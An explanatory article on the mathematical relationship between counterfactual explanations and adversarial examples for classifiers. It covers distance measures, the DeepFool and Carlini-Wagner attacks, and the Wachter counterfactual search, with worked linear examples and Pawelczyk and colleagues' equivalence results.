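# The relationship between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

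## What counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are

A counterfactual explanation describes or shows a nearby input for which a machine-learning model would have given a different output, usually one that the person concerned would have preferred. For example, when a bank's model refuses a loan, the bank might tell the applicant what salary would have been enough. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a photograph of a panda. An image model recognises the panda in the original photograph but gives a different answer after a change too small for the eye to notice. Counterfactual explanations belong to the field of explainable AI and adversarial examples to the study of security and robustness,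 but the two fields share much of their mathematics.

### Classifiers and decision boundaries

The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, functions that take a list of numbers describing a case (its features) and return a class. The features of a loan application might be salary, age and number of open loans, while those of a digital image are the brightness values of its pixels. Most classifiers first compute a score, such as the estimated probability that an applicant will repay, and then compare it with a threshold or pick the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, so that its outputs match the known answers for past cases as closely as possible. The class that a trained model assigns can still differ from the true label, which is the correct class.

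The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates it with a loan model that has only two input features, salary and number of pets. On a chart with pets on the horizontal axis and salary on the vertical, the boundary is a line with approvals above it and refusals below. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is just below the line and could cross it by earning €1,000 more or buying two more pets. Any input on the other side of the line is an alternative input, a neutral term for an input that the model classifies differently from the original.

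### Measuring the size of a change

Defining "nearby" and "slightly" requires a distance function, which measures the size of a change. Four are common. The L0 distance counts the features that change. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

They can disagree even with two features. One simple rule that fits the applicant above is to take the salary in thousands of euros, add half a point for each pet, and approve at 29.5 points or more. The applicant has 28.5 and needs one more point. If €1,000 and one pet each count as one unit of change, here are four ways to get it:

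| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 more salary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 more pets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| €800 more salary and 0.4 more pets | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| €667 more salary and 0.67 more pets | 2 | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Under L1, the shortest way across the boundary is the pay rise alone. Under L2 it is a mixture weighted towards salary, and under L∞ it is equal steps in both features. Under L0, changing only salary and changing only the number of pets are equally short, because each alters one feature. More generally, L1 tends to produce sparse changes, which alter few features, while L2 and L∞ tend to spread a change over many. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, a change spread that thinly can be imperceptible. These distances match human vision only roughly, and Carlini and Wagner, who used L0, L2 and L∞ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural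 Networks* (2016), warned that no distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly.

The distance between two inputs also depends on the units of each feature. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average, then searched for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain L2 distance, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores and changing them adds little to the distance. For one student, it raised the grade average from 3.3 to 3.7 and barely changed the exam score. After the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, the search instead raised the same student's exam score from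 30.5 to 33.0 and left the grade average unchanged. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing robustness, handles the problem by dividing each feature by the range of values it can take.

### Realistic data inside a larger space

The loan rule returns a score for 1.4 pets, which is an impossible number to own. The same problem occurred with the law school network. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first search proposed 2.02 for one student, so Wachter and colleagues had to force the variable to take one of those two values.

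A model accepts any input of the right format, but real cases fill only part of that space. Researchers often call this part the data manifold. Freiesleben sorts the inputs that are missing from a model's training data into a few kinds. A negative number of pets is meaningless, five million pets is meaningful but unrealistic, and an applicant with €29,000 and four pets is realistic. Plausibility means how closely a changed input resembles real data.

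Only a tiny fraction of possible images are realistic. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, each with 256 possible levels, which gives about 10^1888 possible pictures. Nearly all of them look like static. MNIST, the standard training set of handwritten digits at this size, has 60,000 pictures. A digit classifier will still assign a digit to every other possible picture, including those that have no true label.

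### Where adversarial examples came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were testing the seemingly safe assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will also correctly label everything very close to it. For each image, they searched for the smallest L2 change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found such changes for every network and image they tried. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled all the altered versions "ostrich", although they looked like the originals to a person.

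Random noise has no comparable effect, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, deliberately chosen distortions averaging 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a reason why small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n features, and the weights have average size m. If every feature shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the effects add up and the score changes by εmn. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the change is 78.4m. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough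 like them for the same method to work. Other researchers have since disputed whether linearity is the real cause.

The argument led to an attack that needs very little computation, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how a small change in each feature would affect the model's error, then moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the error. At ε = 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered MNIST test digits wrong, although people could still read them easily. The method fixes the size of the change and aims for the largest increase in error, whereas the search of Szegedy and colleagues looks for the closest input that flips the output.

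### Where counterfactual explanations came from

Counterfactual explanations have a precursor in philosophy. David Lewis opened his 1973 book on counterfactuals with the claim that kangaroos without tails would topple over. According to Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), he meant roughly that kangaroos topple over in any situation where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles the actual one as closely as possible. These situations are the "closest possible worlds". The account depends on overall similarity, which is vague and shifts with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of New York and San Francisco, which may count as similar in cost of living but not in topography. Choosing a distance function for a loan model raises a numerical version of the same difficulty.

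Wachter and colleagues brought the idea to automated decisions. In their opening example, a person is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. In general, such an explanation gives the values that led to the actual score and a second set, ideally as close to the first as possible, that would have led to a different score. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. A company can also give one without disclosing or describing the inside of its model.

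Their other starting point was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Recital 71 of the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but recitals are not binding, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that no legally binding right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since found that the regulation does give people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case, in which a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of her credit standing. Giving the person a complex formula does not satisfy the right. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may satisfy it, at least for profiling of this kind, and a counterfactual explanation contains that sort of information.

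### A loan and a digit

Freiesleben illustrates counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples with two loan applications. In the first, a bank's online system rejects an applicant. She asks why and learns that she would have got the loan if her salary were €5,000 a year higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, which she can act on or use to challenge the decision. In the second, the applicant only wants to get past the system. The model has learned from past loans that people with more pets tend to repay, so he reports two more pets than he has, which the bank is unlikely to check. He gets the loan even though his finances haven't changed. Freiesleben counts this second application as an adversarial example.

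The second example is a postal service that uses a classifier to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 whenever an item goes to the wrong address. An engineer wants to know how the classifier tells digits apart, so she looks at a 6 that a search has reshaped into a 5, mainly by altering the stroke at the lower left. The picture suggests that the classifier relies on that stroke, as a person would. A fraudster has a picture of a 0 with stray dots around it, which people still see as a 0 but the classifier reads as a 5.

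### The shared search

In both examples someone wants an input as close as possible to the original that gets a different output. Write *x* for the original input, *x′* for the changed one, *f* for the classifier and *d* for the distance function. The problem is then:

> minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) over all inputs *x′*, subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Often the searcher wants a particular output, such as "approved" or "ostrich", and the condition becomes that *f*(*x′*) equals that output. This problem is hard to solve exactly when *f* is a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the strict condition with a penalty, as did Wachter and colleagues. The computer minimises the sum of two terms, one for the distance from the original input and one for the distance from the desired output. The researcher adjusts the balance between the terms until the output is right or close enough. The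 search adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training, so software that can do one can generally do the other. Wachter and colleagues also ran the search from several random starting points, because it can settle on different answers, and suggested offering a person more than one of them.

The results vary greatly with the kind of data. Wachter and colleagues applied the search to a model that predicts diabetes risk from a short list of medical measurements. With L1 distance, and with values capped at the range found in the training data, it returned explanations that a patient could follow, such as that one person's risk score would have been 0.51 with a 2-hour serum insulin level of 154.3. On images, the same kind of search tends to produce adversarial examples. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with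 Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that standard gradient-based methods for finding counterfactual images are prone to this, making pixel changes that nobody can see. Freiesleben took the reshaped 6 and the dotted 0 from separate studies that used different methods, and the method that produced the 6 had extra components to keep its images realistic.

Researchers still distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples in different ways. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) separates them by purpose, since people make adversarial examples to harm a model and counterfactual examples to understand it. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) reuses counterfactuals that have moved only slightly from the original as adversarial examples in training. The formula does not distinguish between them. In the two-feature loan model, two more pets add one point to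 the score whether the applicant actually gets them or only claims to have them.

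## The view that they are the same mathematical object

The simplest view is that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ only in name, because both are solutions to the same search problem. Wachter and colleagues took this view in 2017. They cited a definition from the security literature, in which an adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and called this essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

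In *DeepFool*, which introduced the attack of that name, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 length, that changes the model's label. The definition includes no true label, attacker or human observer. Applied to a rejected loan application instead of an image, it describes the smallest change that would get the loan approved, which the applicant would want to know. The researchers also justified studying these perturbations as a way to understand what features a classifier uses.

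Wachter and colleagues said that the match holds "under the right choice of distance function". They thought the standard attacks of the time used a poor one, because those attacks made small changes to many variables, and a person needs an explanation that changes only a few. But they treated the distance function as a setting that the searcher can choose, and the rest of the method carried over. They counted it as a strength of counterfactuals that existing attack algorithms could compute them efficiently, even for very large networks.

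### The penalised objective

Written out, the search that Wachter and colleagues ran is:

> minimise λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) over all inputs *x′*

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the changed input, rather than its class, and *y′* is the score the person wants. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Wachter and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score was close enough to *y′*.

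Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, used this objective to give the view its fullest mathematical defence. They compared two ways of finding counterfactuals with three attacks and worked out when the results coincide. They wrote the objective with the weight on the other term:

> minimise (*f*(*x′*) − *s*)² + λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)

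The target score is now *s*. Dividing a sum by a positive number does not change where its minimum lies, so this λ is 1 divided by the λ of Wachter and colleagues. Theirs grows during the search, so this one has to shrink. The formulas below use the version of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Their scores can be negative or positive, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so *s* = 0 is the natural target for a model that approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay.

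### The linear case, step by step

The calculation is exact when the score is linear, that is, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

> *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The decision boundary is then a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two features, on which the score is 0. Write δ for the change *x′* − *x* and *m* for the missing amount of score, *s* − *f*(*x*). Changing the input by δ adds *w*·δ to the score. If the distance is the square of the L2 length, written ‖δ‖², the search has to minimise:

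> (*w*·δ − *m*)² + λ‖δ‖²

Any part of δ at right angles to *w* makes the change longer without affecting the score. The best change therefore points along *w*, and the only open question is its length. Writing δ = *kw* gives an expression with a single unknown, (*k*‖*w*‖² − *m*)² + λ*k*²‖*w*‖². Its slope is zero when *k* = *m*/(λ + ‖*w*‖²), so the penalised counterfactual moves by:

> δ = *m*·*w*/(λ + ‖*w*‖²)

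This closes a fraction ‖*w*‖²/(λ + ‖*w*‖²) of the gap in score. The fraction is below 1 for every positive λ, so the search always stops short of its target, but the shortfall vanishes as λ approaches zero. Setting λ to zero would not work, because the search would no longer penalize distance, and any input with the right score would be a solution, however far away.

DeepFool has no weight to choose. In the linear case it goes straight to the boundary by the shortest route, which is the perpendicular:

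> δ = −*f*(*x*)·*w*/‖*w*‖²

When *s* = 0, the missing score *m* equals −*f*(*x*), and the counterfactual formula becomes the DeepFool formula as λ approaches zero. When the target lies beyond the boundary, for example because a bank requires a 70% chance of repayment, the two results remain |*s*|/‖*w*‖ apart in that limit.

The third method is the attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It also minimises a sum of two terms, but with a different penalty for having the wrong output. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties. The one that worked best is the amount by which the highest score of any other class exceeds the score of the target class, and it drops to zero once the target class is ahead. In a linear model with two classes, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed, this becomes:

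> minimise ‖δ‖² + *c*·max(0, −2*f*(*x* + δ))

Suppose the original score is negative. As long as the changed score is also negative, the best change is δ = *cw*, so a larger constant *c* produces a longer move. The move reaches the boundary when *c* equals −*f*(*x*)/‖*w*‖², where it is the same as the DeepFool step. Beyond the boundary the penalty is zero and only the distance counts, so raising *c* further doesn't change the solution. The squared penalty in the counterfactual search flattens out near the target, so the distance term keeps the solution slightly short of the target, and raising the constant always moves it closer.

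To illustrate the agreement, let *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −10, and start from *x* = (1, 0.5). The score is 3 + 2 − 10 = −5, the target is 0, and ‖*w*‖² = 9 + 16 = 25.

| Method | Setting | Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised counterfactual | λ = 25 | (0.3, 0.4) | −2.5 |
| Penalised counterfactual | λ = 1 | (0.577, 0.769) | −0.19 |
| Penalised counterfactual | λ → 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
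| DeepFool | none | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | *c* = 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4) | −2.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | *c* = 0.2 or more | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

With λ = 25, the counterfactual search stops halfway to the boundary and the decision does not change. With the right settings, all three methods arrive at (1.6, 1.3), which is on the boundary and one unit from the start. A usable result has to go slightly past the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies its final change by 1.02, which gives a change of (0.612, 0.816) and a score of 0.1.

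In a preprint of the same paper, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed a finite best value for the weight, λ = ‖*w*‖²/(‖*w*‖² − 1). They had mistakenly dropped a factor of 1/λ in the algebra, and they noted that the value is negative for some models. In the example it would be about 1.04, which leaves the score at −0.2, still a refusal. The published version uses the limit λ → 0 instead.

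The formulas also show that, for a fixed λ and *s* = 0, the counterfactual falls short of the DeepFool result by a fixed share of the original input's distance to the boundary. The two results are therefore close together when the input is close to the boundary, whatever the value of λ. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrated this with a linear classifier and 5,000 artificial points in two overlapping clusters. In the cases they plotted, the counterfactuals matched the DeepFool results exactly and lay near those of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

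### Searching among realistic inputs

None of these three methods checks whether its result resembles a real case. Researchers in both fields have built methods that do, and Pawelczyk and colleagues found a second equivalence among them. These methods rely on a generative model, a network that learns from examples to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic input. A companion network, the encoder, finds the code for a given input. The search then makes small changes to the code instead of the input, so the model's output should still look like real data.

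The natural adversarial example is an attack of this kind. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a generative model on the MNIST digits, representing each picture as a code of 64 numbers. To attack a classifier, they sampled thousands of codes close to that of the original picture, turned them into pictures and classified those. If no answer changed, they sampled a little further out. Among the pictures that changed the answer, they kept the one whose code was nearest to the original. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made the classifier read it as a 3. Changes that made the classifier label a church as a tower included sharpening the roof and narrowing the building. Zhao and colleagues presented these results as a test of robustness and as a way to see how a classifier makes decisions, which is the usual purpose of a counterfactual explanation.

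Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, developed a counterfactual method along the same lines, called C-CHVAE, for tables that mix different kinds of features, such as income and occupation. They wanted to avoid advice that hardly anyone could follow. In their hypothetical example, a bank refuses credit to a 22-year-old without a college degree. One method's advice is to quadruple a monthly income of $2,500 and cut the number of other loans from five to two. A better method's advice is to reduce credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raise savings from $200 to $600. C-CHVAE's search can change only the free features, not protected ones such as age. The protected features still influence the result because they help determine which codes are typical of people like the applicant.

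Write *E* for the encoder, *G* for the generative model and *h* for the class that the classifier assigns. Without protected features, C-CHVAE looks for a small change δ to the code:

> minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *h*(*G*(*E*(*x*) + δ)) ≠ *h*(*x*)

The natural adversarial attack looks for a new code *z* near the old one:

> minimise ‖*z* − *E*(*x*)‖ subject to *h*(*G*(*z*)) ≠ *h*(*x*)

Substituting *E*(*x*) + δ for *z* turns the attack into the counterfactual search. This proof does not need a linear score, so it covers any classifier, including large neural networks, and in that respect it is stronger than the result for DeepFool. It does require that the two methods share an encoder and a generative model and that no feature is protected. The published methods use different encoders and generative models. Zhao and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which the generator is trained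 against a network that distinguishes its output from real data. C-CHVAE uses a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder and generator are trained together to reproduce the data. Two generative models can give the same input different neighbours, as two distance functions can.

Because both searches sample at random, they can return different results even when they solve the same problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the distance between the results is at most *L*(*r*₁ + *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances in code at which the searches succeeded and *L* is the largest factor by which the generative model can stretch a distance. This guarantee is weak because the proof simply adds the two results' distances from the original, so the bound would hold even if the searches had gone in opposite directions.

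### The experiments

Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested how similar the results are on three real data sets that are common in research on automated decisions. Adult contains census-style records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to decide whether to release them on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. On each data set, they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network. The models were 71% to 85% accurate. The researchers scaled every feature from 0 to 1, used L2 distance throughout, let the searches change every feature, and looked for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one.

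They first tested their proven upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactuals and the adversarial examples from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Every pair stayed within the bounds. This result adds little, because for a linear model the proofs already guarantee it, at least if the searches find exact solutions. The bounds are also loose. They allow for changes perpendicular to *w*, which neither method makes in theory, and as λ shrinks they grow without limit while the actual distance goes to zero.

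Two direct measures of similarity are more informative. One is the share of cases in which the counterfactual and the adversarial example nearly coincide. The researchers divided the L2 distance between the two by the square root of the number of features to get a typical difference per feature. They counted a match if this difference was below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. By this measure, the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search resembled the adversarial examples from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the agreement between C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack was even higher.

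The other measure is a rank correlation. It ranks the features by how much each method changes them, then compares the rankings for two methods. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The search of Wachter and colleagues, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are gradient methods, which follow the slope of the model's score. The other two methods, C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack, are generative. The last column of the table gives the range for pairs of one gradient method and one generative method. All figures are averages over many inputs.

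| Data and model | Wachter search and Carlini-Wagner | Wachter search and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural attack | Gradient with generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
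| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

Every figure in the table compares a counterfactual method with an attack. The figures are high, from 0.88 to 1.00, whenever both methods search in the same way, and they drop only when one method uses a generative model and the other does not. Knowing how a method searches therefore helps to predict its results. If the two fields produced different kinds of object, we would expect all of the figures to be low, so this pattern is good evidence for the view that the mathematics is the same.

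However, the experimental setup produced some of this agreement. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ran the natural adversarial attack with the autoencoder from C-CHVAE. Both programs then solved the same problem with the same networks and a similar random search, so a correlation near 1 mainly confirms that the software works. The correlation might have been lower if the attack had used its own generative model.

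The figures for logistic regression have the opposite problem, as they are too low. In a linear model all three gradient methods move along *w*, whatever their settings, so they should rank the features identically and the correlation should be exactly 1. The actual figures run from 0.88 to 0.95, and the difference must come from how the programs run in practice. One likely cause is Adam, the standard optimisation algorithm used for the counterfactual search, which adjusts the step size for each feature separately and so need not move in a straight line along *w*. Rank correlation also ignores how far each method moves. In the worked example, the change that stops halfway ranks the features in the same order as the one that flips the decision.

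The study also doesn't compare attacks with each other, or the two counterfactual methods with each other, so a figure such as 0.57 is hard to interpret. Two attacks might differ just as much. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier compared the size of the changes that different attacks make. For one digit classifier, the average change was 0.20 times the L2 length of the image for DeepFool, 0.25 for the search of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. If methods that everyone calls attacks can differ this much, a difference between an attack and a counterfactual method is weak evidence that they are different kinds of method.

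### What the equivalence depends on

The proofs for the gradient methods assume a linear score, L2 distance and features that can all change freely, and each assumption matters. In the example with *w* = (3, 4), the shortest change that reaches the boundary under L1 distance is (0, 1.25) rather than (0.6, 0.8), because only the feature with the larger weight changes. If the person cannot change the second feature, the first has to rise by 1.67. The Carlini-Wagner attack was designed for images and keeps every value between 0 and 1. The proof leaves out this limit, which the endpoint (1.6, 1.3) would exceed.

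Pawelczyk and colleagues discussed some of these points. Wachter and colleagues had also scaled each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, and Pawelczyk and colleagues argued that their formulas can account for this scaling. When some features cannot change, they suggested computing the slope only for the others. A defender of the view can go further and make the same changes to the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained how to adapt DeepFool to distances other than L2, and an attacker can also leave some features unchanged. With the same distance and the same free features, the two searches again have the same solution. On this reading, the assumptions in the proofs are settings that both searches must share, and a difference in settings does not create a new kind of object.

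Curved boundaries make the proofs harder but do not necessarily undermine the view. DeepFool handles a neural network by treating its score as linear around the current input, stepping to where the boundary would then be, and repeating this until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that this may miss the smallest change. Suppose that the score is *x*₁*x*₂ − 1 and the search starts at (1, 0.25), where the score is −0.75. The first DeepFool step leads to about (1.18, 0.96), which is 0.73 away and already past the boundary, so the search ends. The closest point on the boundary is about (1.30, 0.77), only 0.60 away, and an exact counterfactual search would find it. The change that leads to this point is also the smallest adversarial perturbation by the definition in *DeepFool*, so the two fields still have the same goal here, even though the DeepFool algorithm misses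 it.

Approximation of this kind is normal in both fields. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum, but that neural networks' losses are not convex. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest *c* that produced a successful attack. The result was within 5% of the best they could find with any *c* in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

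A shared search is enough for many practical purposes. The training method in *Counterfactual Training* reuses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, so a single search produces both. The same paper describes a method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that makes a model easy to attack in one direction, towards the favourable decision, so that people who receive an unfavourable decision are more likely to have a way to reverse it. This method treats a successful attack and an available recourse as the same thing.

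A more basic mismatch is that a counterfactual in the tradition of David Lewis is a statement about all of the closest possible worlds, whereas an attacker needs only one input that works. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore define a closest-world counterfactual explanation so that it covers every input that flips the output at the minimum distance, joined by "or". Szegedy and colleagues noted that there may be several closest images and picked one arbitrarily. The two approaches give the same result in the linear case with L2 distance, because a flat boundary has exactly one closest point. Under L0, a pay rise and extra pets tie in the two-feature loan model, so a single alternative input gives only half of the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues also propose explanations that describe a whole region of inputs, by stating conditions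 on a few features that guarantee a changed prediction wherever they hold.

This objection can be met by comparing sets instead of points, because the set of all closest alternative inputs is the same whether an attacker or a bank computes it. Wachter and colleagues already recommended giving people several counterfactuals. The remaining claim is that, given a model, an original input, a distance measure and a list of features that may change, the closest alternative inputs are the same for both fields. This is true almost by definition for exact searches, and Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that well-known algorithms also reach the same result under stated conditions. They asked whether organisations that give out counterfactuals are tricking their own models, and how a decision maker could distinguish an attack from a counterfactual explanation. The two inputs and the model are not enough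 to tell them apart.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples could coincide in every case that the theorems cover and still be different concepts, with different criteria for what counts as each. Similarly, a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so a search for either property finds the same triangles. The two properties are still different, since a rhombus has equal sides but can have unequal angles.

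The definitions differ in at least one way. Carlini and Wagner required the new label to differ from the image's correct label, whereas the definition in *DeepFool* compares it with the model's original label. For a model that is right 80% of the time, they noted, the easiest attack changes nothing on the remaining 20% of images, because the model already gets them wrong, whereas a counterfactual explanation always requires some change. Freiesleben gives the example of a classifier that never errs, which has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift accept the formal equivalence but look for a difference in whether the changed inputs mean anything to people. Pawelczyk, who led the work on the theorems, had earlier written with Broelemann and Kasneci in 2019 that counterfactuals do not fool a classifier in the classical sense, because people have to make a real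 effort to get the result they want.

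## The view that they differ in purpose and constraints

If the two inputs and the model are not enough to tell an attack from an explanation, the difference may lie in what people want the changed input for. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) identifies the main difference as whether the intent is to fool the model or to explain it. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018) similarly held that an adversarial example is meant to flip a decision, while a counterfactual explanation tells someone how the features would have to change to get a different result.

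On this view, the two fields solve similar problems, but their different aims impose different constraints, which lead them to different inputs. A rejected applicant needs an explanation that is short enough to understand and suggests changes she can make, while a fraudster needs changes that the bank will not notice.

### Requirements on explanations and attacks

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, surveyed 39 papers that propose ways of computing counterfactual explanations. They wrote that the terms from the two fields "are not interchangeable", because the optimisation problems are similar but the requirements differ. They took the objective of Wachter and colleagues and added requirements one at a time, which gave:

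> minimise λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) + *g*(*x′* − *x*) + *l*(*x′*; *X*) over all *x′* in *A*

The set *A* contains only inputs that the person could reach, a requirement called actionability, so it rules out a change of race or country of origin. The term *g* penalises changes to many features, which encourages sparsity, and *l* penalises inputs unlike the training data *X*, which encourages plausibility. Verma and colleagues also wanted the changes to be consistent with cause and effect. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage to a woman called Alice. She could not follow advice to become ten years younger, but she might get the mortgage by raising her income by $10,000 or taking a master's degree. If she took the degree, she would also be older by the time she graduated.

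By their account, attacks often target images and aim for changes that people cannot see. Such changes usually alter many pixels slightly, which is the opposite of sparsity. Attackers also often go far past the decision boundary to make the model confident in its wrong answer, and they rarely consider realism, actionability or cause and effect.

Some of these contrasts are firmer than others. Cause and effect separates real changes from false reports, since studying for a degree makes Alice older and lying about one does not. But Wachter and colleagues deliberately left cause and effect out of their method, because they wanted people to be able to check their own data for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. The distance past the boundary is a weaker contrast, because DeepFool stops just beyond it. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples far from the boundary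 transfer better between models, so going further helps an attacker who cannot see the real model. Going further could also help Alice, because the bank may have changed its model by the time she applies again.

Counterfactual methods themselves often fail to meet the requirements. Verma and colleagues compared 29 methods and found that 18 encouraged sparsity, 11 kept their results close to the training data, 10 considered which features a person could or would change, and 3 respected causal relations, but none did all four.

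More recently, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) took a similar position in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*. They wrote that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples in the extra properties people expect of them, but that no existing method optimises all the common properties. The objective of their method, DANCE, which they developed to advise email marketers, has terms for closeness, sparsity, plausibility and diversity. Its remaining term, which makes the decision change, has the same form as the penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the two objectives differ mainly in the terms for the extra properties.

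### How a requirement changes the answer

In the linear example, with *w* = (3, 4) and an original score of −5, any change that adds 5 points reaches the boundary. The smallest such change depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Smallest change | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| L1 distance | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 |
| L∞ distance | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.01 |
| Second feature fixed | (1.67, 0) | 1.67 |
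| L2 distance, with changes to the second feature counting double | (1.15, 0.38) | 1.22 |

Under L1, the whole change goes to the second feature, because each unit there adds 4 points instead of 3. L∞ counts only the larger of the two changes, so changing both features by the same amount adds no distance over changing just one. Changing both by one unit adds 7 points, so gaining 5 points requires changing each by 5/7, or about 0.71.

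The last row fits both a person who would find it difficult to change the second feature and a fraudster who expects the bank to check that feature. The calculation is the same whether it measures effort or the risk of being caught.

A requirement can also rule out every answer. If neither feature could go above 1, the highest possible score would be 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, which is still a refusal, so neither the applicant nor an attacker could get an approval.

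These differences grow with the number of features. Suppose that a linear image model gives each of 784 pixels a weight of 0.1 and the score has to rise by 5. Minimizing the L∞ distance would change every pixel by 5/78.4, or about 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be hard to see. The sparsest solution would turn 50 pixels from black to white, because no pixel can change by more than 1. In a model like this, a search for an unnoticeable change and a search for a short explanation produce very different images.

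### Unsuitable distances and impossible worlds

Wachter and colleagues saw two problems with using the standard attacks as explanations. The attacks' distance functions usually spread a change over many variables, and the altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so did not come from a "possible world". They considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close. They did not expect counterfactuals to explain images reliably until researchers found better ways to characterise such data.

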